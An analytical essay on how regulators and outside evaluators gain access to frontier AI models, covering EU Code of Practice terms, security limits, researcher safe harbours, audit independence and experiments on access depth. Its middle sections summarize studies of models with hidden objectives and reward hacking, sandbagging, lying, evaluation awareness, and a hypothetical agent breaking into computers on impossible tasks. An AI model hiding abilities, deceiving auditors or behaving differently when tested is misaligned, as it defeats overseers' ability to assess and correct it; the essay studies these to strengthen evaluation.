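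The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, although evaluators have sometimes had a week or less. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer evaluation may delay the release, and if the company keeps changing the model in the meantime, the evaluators will test a different version from the one it releases. Freezing the model would prevent this but delay the release further. Alternatively, the company could list its changes and let the evaluators repeat their most important tests on the final version.

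Companies can easily supply information in a form that evaluators cannot use. OpenAI once assured METR that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Giving such an assurance takes little effort, and an evaluator cannot use it to judge how well the company ran its own tests. The Code goes further and requires companies to provide the system prompt, relevant training data and past results where appropriate. The list in Article 2 covers technical access in a Commission evaluation, so the Commission may also need to make a request under Article 91 to get explanations of how the company built the model.

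These terms affect one another. Evaluators can make little use of hundreds of pages of documents if they have only a week. Deeper access can partly make up for a short visit, because evaluators who can see the model's word probabilities get more precise results from fewer queries.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) provides a check on all these terms by requiring the company to tell the AI Office, before release, what access and resources it gave the evaluators, or to arrange for the evaluators to report this themselves. Evaluators who report directly can complain about a slow connection or a missing document without the company editing the complaint, but the company chooses which route to use.

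### Logging and secrecy

A company that records an evaluator's queries can prepare its next version for them. Under the Code, the company may not store or analyse evaluators' queries and results without permission during the assessment before release. After release it may do both to assess and reduce systemic risk, although it still needs permission to train on them. Evaluators who plan to reuse a test should therefore assume that the company knows the test once they have run it on a released model.

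The Commission can have the company switch off logging only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. That leaves room for a compromise in which the company records who connected and when, which would help it catch an intruder, but not what the evaluators asked.

Companies also protect their secrets by restricting what evaluators may say. Experts whom the Commission appoints must keep sensitive information confidential, maintain security protocols throughout their appointment and observe the duty of professional secrecy in the EU treaties. Under the Code, evaluators must agree to protect commercial secrets only if they need access to those secrets. This limit is sensible, because a broad confidentiality agreement could silence an evaluator who had seen nothing secret. It could also stop the evaluator from warning a regulator about a danger, unless the agreement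 expressly allowed such warnings.

### Publication and redaction

Articles 2 to 4 do not require the Commission to publish an evaluation, and the experts' duty of secrecy prevents them from publishing confidential findings. If the Commission cites the evaluation in its preliminary findings in proceedings that could lead to a fine, it must give the company a copy, with confidential parts removed where necessary, so the company may see more than the public does. The regulation bars the Commission from disclosing business secrets from those proceedings to others, but has no rule on whether it should publish the rest.

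There are good reasons to withhold some findings, such as instructions for defeating a safeguard. But customers, researchers and other governments could not act on withheld findings, and outsiders could not check whether the Commission had responded sensibly. The Commission could reduce this problem by committing in each access decision to publish a summary that gives the version tested, the main findings and any limits on the evaluators' access.

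Evaluators under the Code have somewhat more control. When the company sends their reports to the AI Office, it must leave publication to the evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality duties allow. A contract that defines confidential information broadly could therefore leave them with little or no control over publication. After release, the company can normally delay publication by up to 30 business days, and by longer if disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk. The Code does not say who decides whether it would. Even the normal delay is six weeks, long enough for a company that updates its model every six weeks to replace the version before the public reads about its faults.

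Redaction can do similar damage to a published report. The Commission could give its own experts the right METR's team had at OpenAI to state whether anything important was missing.

### Cost

The free access that the Code requires after release can be worth a lot of money. If each of the million requests above used 5,000 tokens at $10 per million tokens, the bill would be $50,000, not counting the researchers' pay. A company that charged its normal prices would therefore exclude most academics even if it approved every application.

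Evaluators also need salaries, and the Code makes it difficult for them to rely on the company for their pay. It defines an "independent external" evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. It does not specify how much money creates dependence. An evaluator that earns 60% of its income from one developer surely depends on it, while one that earns 2% probably does not. A fixed limit would make the definition easier to apply, though an evaluator with many small clients might still soften a report to keep them.

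### The security case for limits

Companies have reasons to restrict access other than hiding bad results. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Anyone could then use it, and Meta could not take it back.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, brought together evaluators, developers and security specialists to work out how to manage such risks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, set out the result, which draws on 39 experts and had Google's support. They group the risks into seven categories:

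- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of how the company built it;
- manipulation of the model;
- ways around its safeguards;
- accidental exposure;
- stolen login details;
- access that continues after it should have ended.

Hurel and colleagues' matrix rates how much each kind of access adds to each risk. Permission to change the model's internals is the most dangerous overall, because somebody could plant a backdoor or remove safeguards. Permission to read the internals carries a high risk of theft. Ordinary queries are among the safest kinds of access, but the matrix rates them as high-risk for finding ways around safeguards. Evaluators often send queries for that purpose, so a high rating cannot by itself justify refusing access. The ratings are expert judgements, which they call indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical.

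The framework proposes technical, procedural and contractual controls. Some cost evaluators little, such as hardware security keys and login details that expire automatically. Others could hollow out the access:

- A connection that allows only a defined set of tests prevents the open-ended probing that can reveal unexpected faults.
- Reviewing the pattern of an evaluator's queries, which the framework assigns to the developer alone, shows the company what the evaluator is testing.
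- An environment from which nobody can export data protects the weights but may leave the evaluator without evidence for a disputed finding.

The framework also treats long-lasting access as a risk, which conflicts with the case for recurring access. The company could issue new login details for each visit, but the law would have to make renewal automatic unless the company could show a specific security problem. Otherwise the company could refuse access at each renewal. Hurel and colleagues wrote for private evaluators and excluded regulators, so a company could not simply cite their controls against the Commission.

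*Controlled facilities* are another way to reduce the risk of leaks. Evaluators work on the company's premises, as METR's team did at OpenAI, or on its servers, and the weights never leave the company. On-site supervision makes theft harder, but it can also make evaluators more cautious about what they test, and they may have to use the company's tools. A facility run by a regulator would be more independent, but it would give thieves another place to attack.

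*Secure computing* could protect both the company's model and the evaluator's tests. In a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer processes data that even the computer's operator cannot read. The company would load the model, the evaluator would load the tests, and only the results would come out, so the evaluator could not copy the weights and the company could not study the tests. The evaluator would also need proof that the company had loaded the right model. Charnock and colleagues point out that secure computing tools must become more efficient at large computations before companies can rely on them at scale, and that secure enclaves still require all parties to be online at once. For now, these tools are more likely to suit a narrow test than a full evaluation of a leading model.

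Security measures also take staff time, and a company may have few people with the right experience. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the company appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation and that both sides follow common standards, so they don't have to negotiate every term from scratch. Standards would also make it easier to tell a real security concern from an excuse, because a company that wanted stricter limits than usual would have to explain why.

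### Who may evaluate

The choice of evaluator is one of the terms of access. Under Article 4 of the implementing regulation, the Commission can select experts through a call for applications, a standing list, direct appointment of Scientific Panel members or a procurement procedure. It weighs the expert's contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months and must check the expert's security arrangements under Article 3. The expert must declare any interests and remain independent throughout the appointment.

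The Commission must also consider an expert's previous appointments to evaluate models on its behalf. The regulation gives no reason for this. Repeated appointments give an expert experience, but they could also make the expert dependent on the Commission, which a company under investigation might reasonably worry about.

The company can object with "reasoned observations" that an expert does not meet the criteria in the AI Act. If the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove this, the Commission may end the appointment, but it does not have to. A lower standard of proof would let companies delay an evaluation by objecting to each expert in turn. The rule mistakenly refers to observations under paragraph 4 of Article 3 instead of paragraph 5, but its meaning is clear.

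The Code's requirements for evaluators whom companies engage are less exact. These evaluators need significant expertise in the risk they are testing, experience evaluating models, suitable security and, where necessary, an agreement to protect secrets. In June 2026 the European Commission invited specialists to an online workshop, planned for mid-July, on how independent and qualified these evaluators should be. It chose participants for their record in evaluating advanced models or their writing on the subject. That made sense because they know the work, but many could be subject to the rules they were advising on and might favour standards that their own organisations already met.

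Strict standards could also reduce the number of evaluations. The leading evaluators have often worked with several developers, so a ban on all past ties would exclude much of the available experience. Raising the standard without training more evaluators would make it easier for companies to use the Code's exception for when they find nobody qualified. The AI Office could make that exception harder to claim by publishing a list of evaluators it accepts. It already has a Network of Evaluators, but people join by attending a workshop and agreeing to take part, so membership does not show that they are qualified.

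### Lawsuits and account bans

Researchers who test a model without an invitation risk having the company close their accounts or sue them. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) examined the policies of seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. The developers' terms of service prohibited much of this research, including attempts to defeat the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to find out whether the models threatened national security.

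The brief proposes a *safe harbour*, which is a promise or rule that protects good-faith researchers. Criminals would claim to be researchers too, and the Code deals with this by attaching conditions to its ban on "legal or technical retaliation". Evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or use their findings to threaten anyone, and they must follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. A thief or blackmailer would break at least one of these conditions. The protection appears among the rules for evaluators whom companies admit after release, so a company could argue that it does not cover a researcher the company never selected.

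American law offers researchers less protection. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, published by the research-advocacy project disclose.io in August 2026, reviewed ten state measures on advanced AI, four of which had become law. None contained a safe harbour for researchers, and neither did the federal FRONTIER Act. The Department of Justice tells prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but its policy gives researchers no enforceable right and does not stop companies from suing. An exemption in copyright law lets researchers bypass some technical protections but provides no defence under other laws. The Copyright Office is considering whether to renew it.

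Connecticut's law comes closest to helping. It defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, or beyond what the owner has authorised, so an authorised test does not count as one. This could discourage companies from treating such tests as misuse, but it does not forbid them from closing the tester's account. It also does little to help someone who tests the AI model itself against the company's wishes.

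HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to report security flaws, is trying to fill the gap with a voluntary framework modelled partly on the Justice Department's policy, according to CyberScoop. Companies could adopt it without waiting for legislation. But the developers least willing to accept outside testing are also the least likely to adopt it, so it would most help researchers who already faced the least risk.

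Any legal protection must define who counts as a researcher. New York's law on advanced AI exempts accredited universities doing academic research from the duties it places on developers, but gives independent researchers no equivalent exemption. The disclose.io review warns that a similar preference for institutions could exclude skilled people who work alone. It asks developers to publish what independent researchers must do to qualify for access. Clear criteria would let developers check an applicant's identity and past conduct without requiring a university post.

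Even full protection from lawsuits would not guarantee evaluators a usable model. When Hugging Face's staff investigated the July attack, nobody had threatened to sue them or close their accounts, but the safety filters on commercial models blocked their first attempts to analyse the evidence. They had to run a model with published weights on their own computers. A safe harbour for evaluators therefore also needs a way to have the filters relaxed, and the company will have to decide whom it trusts with that, unless a regulator does.

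## How much access, data and computing power an evaluation needs

Relaxed filters and fair terms let evaluators start work, but someone still has to decide how much access to the model's internals they need. Several experiments have measured the value of deeper access.

### The argument over black-box access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that evaluators with only black-box access will miss serious faults, because they can try only a tiny fraction of possible requests. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a request contains three particular words in a row. A vocabulary of 10,000 common words allows a trillion such phrases, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take more than 30 years. An evaluator with white-box access can search faster by using gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change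 the output.

Casper and colleagues add that black-box evaluators cannot test a model and its filters separately. A company that knows the test questions can also correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault. They therefore want evaluators to have "outside-the-box" access too, which covers the training data, code, documents and results of the company's own tests.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argued that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs. It works on any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and in their view guarantees results that reflect how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee is sound for a simple program that gives everyone the same answer, but much weaker for a language model, which may recognise a test and answer differently.

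Both papers treat queries as essential, so the practical dispute is over how much deeper access adds and whether an evaluator who is refused it can compensate by other means. Sarah Cen later studied that question with Salil Goyal and Daniel Ho.

### Varying three resources together

In their November 2026 experiments, Goyal and colleagues varied the auditor's access to the model, the number of queries and the auditor's computing power. The method works as follows:

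1. The researchers choose a question to which they already know the answer, such as whether a reply is a lie.
2. They train a small neural network, called a *probe*, to answer it from the information an auditor would have. The probe stands in for the auditor, and its size represents the auditor's computing power.
3. They repeat this for every combination of access, queries and probe size, with several probe designs, and keep the best score for each combination.
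4. They draw lines through the combinations that score the same.

These lines are *level curves*, like the contours that join points of equal height on a map. If a curve slopes, an auditor can use less of one resource and get the same result by using more of another. If the curve runs parallel to the access axis, more access does not improve the audit.

### Fairness gaps

To test fairness audits, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes such as "approve" and "refuse". Each sorted invented cases with five features. The probe had to estimate the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups.

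Going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. Using a larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small gain from internal access makes sense, because a fairness gap is a difference between outputs, which the auditor can already see.

Computing power probably helps because of the method used. A probe has to learn how to turn a batch of answers into an estimate of the gap between groups, whereas a human auditor can just subtract one average from another. More queries help any auditor. Suppose a model approves 62% of men's loan applications and 47% of women's. With 50 applications from each group, the margin of error on the 15-point gap is about 19 points, so the auditor cannot rule out equal treatment. With 2,000 from each group, it falls to about 3 points. Even at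 ten requests a minute, 4,000 queries would take less than seven hours.

### Manipulated answers

In the second task, a dishonest company receives a query about one case and returns the model's answer to a different one. A lender might hide a refusal this way by reporting the answer for a similar applicant whom the model approved. The probe had to identify the honest answers. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers for this test and measured the chance that the probe would rate a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

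With only the classifier's yes-or-no answer, the probe stayed at about 0.50 regardless of how many queries or how much computing power it had. The model's raw score, which shows how confident it was, added 0.08 on average. The internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Together these brought the average to roughly 0.69, better than guessing but far from reliable. Adding queries helped up to about 100 per model.

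The simulated company deliberately chose substitutes about which the model was equally confident. When the researchers dropped that precaution, the raw score alone was enough to detect the manipulation almost every time. Grey-box access may therefore be enough to catch a company that doesn't take this precaution.

A company that fakes answers could also try to fake the internal signals. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder, because the signals from many layers would have to be consistent, but an auditor would need many samples and a good probe to notice an inconsistency. It would be safer for the evaluator to run an authentic copy of the model and compute the answers itself.

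### Lies

The third task used large language models with published weights: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are billions of parameters). Each model had judged simple factual statements, sometimes under a hidden instruction to deceive. Under that instruction, Llama was asked whether Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was the name of a city, and replied that it was a kind of Kyrgyz food. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

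Access to the internal layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Increasing the number of replies from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 when the probe had no access to internal layers, but only about 0.06 when it did.

The table gives the average scores for the largest probe:

| Model | Word probabilities, 3,000 replies | One internal layer, 100 replies | One internal layer, 3,000 replies |
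|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

On Mistral, a probe with one internal layer scored 0.884 using 180 replies, almost exactly what a probe with word probabilities scored using 3,000. An auditor who was refused the layer could therefore make up for it with about 17 times as many replies. On Gemma, it would take about 30 times as many. On Llama and Qwen, more replies did not make up for the missing layer within the range tested, because a probe without the layer scored worse on 3,000 replies than a probe with it scored on 100.

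A regulator could use such a rate in negotiations by offering to accept word probabilities if the company allowed many more queries. But the rate varied so much between models that one model's rate would be a poor guide to another's. To measure a new model's rate, an auditor would need internal access, which the two sides would still be negotiating.

The probes also learned to detect one kind of lie rather than lying in general. With full access and 3,000 replies, they averaged 0.99 on instructed lies but only 0.67 on lies they had not trained on. When the new lies were wrong answers that a model chose after the user had stated a harmful purpose, the probes did no better than guessing on Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47). Extra replies and deeper access sometimes made the probes worse at detecting new kinds of lies, probably because they adapted too closely to their training examples.

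### How far these results go

Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers and invented data, so their results are weak evidence of the size of the effect in a commercial product. In the fairness and manipulation tasks, the researchers trained each probe on more than 1,000 similar models for which they knew the correct answer. A real evaluator normally has one model and does not know the answer.

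Goyal and colleagues describe their scores as a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve, because somebody might invent a better probe or a method that uses no probe. The level curves, however, are biased upward because they show the best of 64 runs as measured on the test data, and a real auditor gets only one attempt. The figures in the table above avoid this bias because they are averages of all 64 runs.

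The experiments support the general claim that the value of access depends on the question the evaluator is trying to answer. They give weaker support for any specific number in a law, such as how many queries or layers an evaluator should get.

### The search for a hidden objective

Evaluators often do not know what they are looking for, so a probe trained on known examples would be little help. In 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, tested this situation with a game. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the automated scoring systems that developers use in training. For example, the model had learned that these systems gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate where it did not belong.

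Four teams then had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model through an interface and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used *sparse autoencoders*, tools that break a network's activations into features people can often interpret.

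The game is good evidence that deeper access helps, but it cannot show which part of that access mattered. The teams with deeper access received both the weights and the training data, and the training data included documents describing the flaws that the model exploited. A fault that arose by accident might leave no such documents. Four teams are also too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill.

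Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or opposing AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then investigated each version and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

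With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. It did best with tools that need no access to the network's internals. The best of these raised the success rate to 58.0% by having a second AI model write many varied openings for the tested model to continue as plain text. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Tools that read or altered the model's activations did less well. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but on models with stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone.

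Internal access can still be useful. In one group of models that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 15 with plain-text continuation. The agent also used the internal tools badly. It sometimes followed false leads, and it could not always turn a relevant clue into the right guess. A human expert or a stronger AI agent might do better.

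An evaluator would still need more than a customer account to reproduce the best results, because many commercial products do not let users write the start of the model's reply or have it continue raw text, although both count as black-box methods. On the hardest group, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Several of the study's co-authors work at Anthropic, which has an interest in evidence that evaluators do not need access to its models' internals. The models and the agent are public, so others can check the result.

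### Hidden abilities

A model may also perform below its true ability, which could lead evaluators to report a dangerous model as safe. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect this. One team, working with the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners, prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and a second team had to identify those models.

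After 160 person-hours with the models' outputs and activations, the second team had judged one of the five correctly. It had missed an underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. The team then received permission to train the models, and after 80 more hours it had judged two of the five correctly. Random guessing would have got two or three right.

Training was still the most useful tool. A single correct worked example restored the full performance of every underperforming model, but it sometimes improved the harmless ones too, so the team still could not tell them apart. A regulator checking whether a model can help with a cyberattack needs to know what the model can do after training, not whether it was hiding the ability. Permission to retrain the model may therefore matter more than permission to look inside it.

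Taylor and colleagues caution that models deliberately built to conceal an ability may be easier to unlock than one that conceals an ability without having been built to. They used only one team of evaluators and one underlying model, so they could not estimate how often such audits succeed.

### Models that recognise a test

Testing assumes that a model behaves the same way with evaluators as with customers. Researchers call a model's ability to distinguish testing from ordinary use *evaluation awareness*. A model might detect that a scenario is implausible or that a question resembles a published benchmark, and then refuse a harmful request that it would have accepted from a customer. The evaluator would record good behaviour and could not tell from the reply that anything was wrong.

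Some models mention in their written reasoning that they suspect they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3% for earlier models, according to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, declined to judge whether an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was misaligned because the model voiced such suspicions too often for the results to be reliable (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*).

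Reading the model's reasoning catches only some of these cases. Heidari and colleagues found an internal signal in each of six open models that separated test prompts from ordinary conversation, with a score above 0.7 at the best layer. At most 6.1% of any model's replies contained even a weak sign of suspicion, and the internal signal barely predicted which replies those would be. The test prompts came from benchmarks and the ordinary ones from real chats, so the signal may partly reflect a difference in style. But when the researchers artificially strengthened it in four of the models, they voiced more suspicion, so the signal is connected to what the models write.

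*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* concludes that black-box evaluators, who monitor only outputs, will systematically miss cases where a model acts on an unstated awareness that it is being evaluated. In *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, Aranguri proposes detecting this awareness from the model's output probabilities, which would require grey-box access.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, reports that when Anthropic suppressed internal features of Sonnet 4.5 linked to fake or suspicious content, the model voiced less suspicion but misbehaved more. Its good results in ordinary tests were therefore partly due to its suspicion. An experiment on eight open models found a much smaller effect. Averaged across the models,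 answers differed by at most 3.7 percentage points depending on whether the model had voiced suspicion, although some models' answers differed much more on particular topics.

One reason for the disagreement may be that suspicion takes different forms. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that the model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it interpreted the situation as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it interpreted it as a test of its limits. Averaging the two would hide most of that difference. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that six measures of awareness were barely correlated, and recommends rewriting tests to look like ordinary use.

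Evaluators can do that rewriting through an ordinary interface. They can also use accounts that the company does not recognise, which makes it harder for the company to treat them differently. To find out whether the model still detected the test, they need signals from inside the model, and even those give an uncertain answer.

### Which questions need internal access

Testing through an ordinary interface can prove that a fault exists much more easily than it can rule one out. One forbidden image proves that a chatbot can produce them. If the chatbot refuses all of 1,000 requests, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that it would produce a forbidden image for fewer than about 0.3% of similar requests. A service that received 100 million such requests a day could still produce up to about 300,000 forbidden images daily. The estimate also covers only requests like those in the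 test, and it fails if the model detected the test.

This suggests the following starting points for a regulator:

| Question | Access likely to be needed |
|---|---|
| Does the product treat two groups differently? | An ordinary interface and a few thousand realistic cases |
| Can a user obtain a forbidden output? | An ordinary account |
| Could the model help with a cyberattack? | A version without safeguards, and permission to retrain it |
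| Does the model tell a kind of lie that evaluators can reproduce? | Word probabilities and many replies, or one internal layer and fewer replies |
| Did the company report the model's real answers? | Internal layers, including the one nearest the input, or a copy that the evaluator runs |
| Does the model have a hidden objective? | Raw text continuation, the weights and the training data, with no assurance of success |

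The European Commission can use the table to justify a demand for access, which must suit the purpose of the evaluation. To check for a known kind of lie, it could ask for the activations of only the layer nearest the output, which would give the company less reason to fear a leak than a request for the whole network. That request would be less well suited to checking for faked answers, because it would omit the layer nearest the input, which helped the probes detect manipulation. To search for a hidden objective, the Commission should request the training data as well as access to the model, because the three teams that found one in 2025 had both.

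## Why complete access can still yield an empty evaluation

The teams that found the hidden objective in 2025 were also free to follow any clue. An access order can secure the weights and training data but not necessarily that freedom. A company that still chooses the evaluator, writes the questions or decides what anyone may publish can fully comply with the order and be fairly sure that no embarrassing findings will become public.

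*Formal compliance* means meeting the letter of an access or audit duty, as when a company opens its model on the required day or an auditor signs a report before the deadline. A *substantive evaluation* is one that can find the fault it looks for and report it. A researcher who finds a serious flaw through an ordinary account and publishes it has carried out one, even though no law required it.

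### A test with five conditions

An evaluation is substantive if it meets these conditions:

1. *A question that matters.* The answer could change what customers, regulators or the public ought to do.
2. *A method that can detect the fault.* If the fault exists, the evaluator will probably find it. Evaluators can check this by trying the method on a model with a known fault.
3. *Independence.* The evaluator does not lose money, access or future work by reporting a fault.
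4. *Disclosure.* The people who rely on the evaluation learn the result and its limits.
5. *A consequence.* Somebody has the power and a reason to act on a bad result.

Consequences for a bad result belong in the test, although they don't directly help an evaluator find faults. If the company and the evaluator expect no consequences, the company has little reason to fix a fault and the evaluator has little reason to look hard for one.

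Suppose a company gives an evaluator the full weights of its model, the training data and plenty of computing power for a month. The contract contains one question, written by the company, which is whether the model refuses requests for help breaking into computers. The evaluator sends 10,000 such requests in many languages and disguises, and the model refuses 9,990 of them. The evaluator accurately reports a refusal rate of 99.9%.

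In the second week the evaluator also notices that when the model works as an agent and cannot finish a task by permitted means, it sometimes breaks into other computers without anyone asking it to. The contract does not cover this, so the evaluator may neither investigate nor mention it. Meanwhile, a researcher with an ordinary customer account gives the model a few impossible tasks, sees the same behaviour within days and publishes it, producing a more useful evaluation with far less access.

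The company's question was reasonable, since customers would want to know the answer, and outsiders can ask useless questions too. A question should be judged by whether its answer is important to the people relying on it. The harm in the example came from the rule that the evaluator could ask nothing else. METR's team at OpenAI also worked from an agreed list, but six of its seven questions closely followed METR's own. A law could let the company propose questions, provided that the evaluator may add others and may tell the regulator about any serious danger it finds. This would expose the company to a more open-ended search, although a time limit would restrict it.

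### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on independence comes from factory audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could pollute heavily had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, the rules already required auditors to be recertified by the regulator every two years and barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years running. An auditor that filed a false report could lose its certificate.

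Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, some of whom also tested more frequent inspections in Gujarat, examined these audits in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They sent staff from independent engineering colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements without warning. Among plants under the ordinary rules, auditors had reported that 93% met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors had put 73% of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, while the colleges found 19% there. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

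The price of an audit helps explain this. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed the system for two years:

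1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
2. They paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
3. The colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without announcing their visits.
4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the rechecks.

False reports of compliance fell from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues think the plants polluted less because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. A truthful report could lead to serious penalties for the worst polluters, and in the year before the experiment the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

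In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time. The same firms reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied than at the plants where the old ones did. The auditors already knew how to measure pollution, and the terms of their work determined whether they reported it.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group received all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, a higher fee does little if a plant can still hire the most lenient auditor. The reform also did not end false reporting. Auditors still placed 39% of the reformed plants in the band just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

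Very large platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA) and large AI developers under Illinois's new law also choose their auditors. A regulator could instead draw an auditor at random from an approved list, pay the fee from a fund to which all developers contribute, and have a second evaluator repeat a fifth of the tests. This would be harder than in Gujarat. The list would be short because few evaluators can test a leading model, and many of them have worked for the developers. Two honest evaluators may also disagree about whether a model is dangerous, whereas two instruments in the same chimney should roughly agree. The company would have to keep a frozen copy of the model, because the second evaluator cannot check the first one's results on a different version.

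### Who decides whether the duty applies

An auditor's honesty makes no difference if the company can decide that it does not need an audit. New York City's Local Law 144, which the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced since July 2023, regulates software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains that an employer may not use such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices.

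The audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, women have an *impact ratio* of 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each. The study confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices under New York City's law on automated hiring tools. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, a situation the study calls *null compliance*. The law applies only if the tool's output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor or overrules a human judgement,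 and the employer decides whether that describes its own practice. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one of them would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

Employers can also keep bad results to themselves. Nearly all of the 386 impact ratios the researchers found were above 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This may be rational, because a single continuing violation at $1,500 a day costs at most $547,500 a year, and publishing a poor ratio could help applicants win a much more expensive discrimination case.

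Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected all 116 audits they could find, and 53% of these contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results are compatible, since each audit contains many ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to count. Some of the audits used weak methods. Some auditors had given fake applicants random scores, which don't measure how the tool treats real people, and 83% of the audits were missing the race or sex of some applicants.

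Missing data can hide a large gap. Where audits disclosed the number of missing applicants, Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far they could change the ratios. Under the extreme assumption that all the missing applicants belonged to the group under study, up to 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share was 28%. One auditor nevertheless declared that tools had "passed" when it lacked data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

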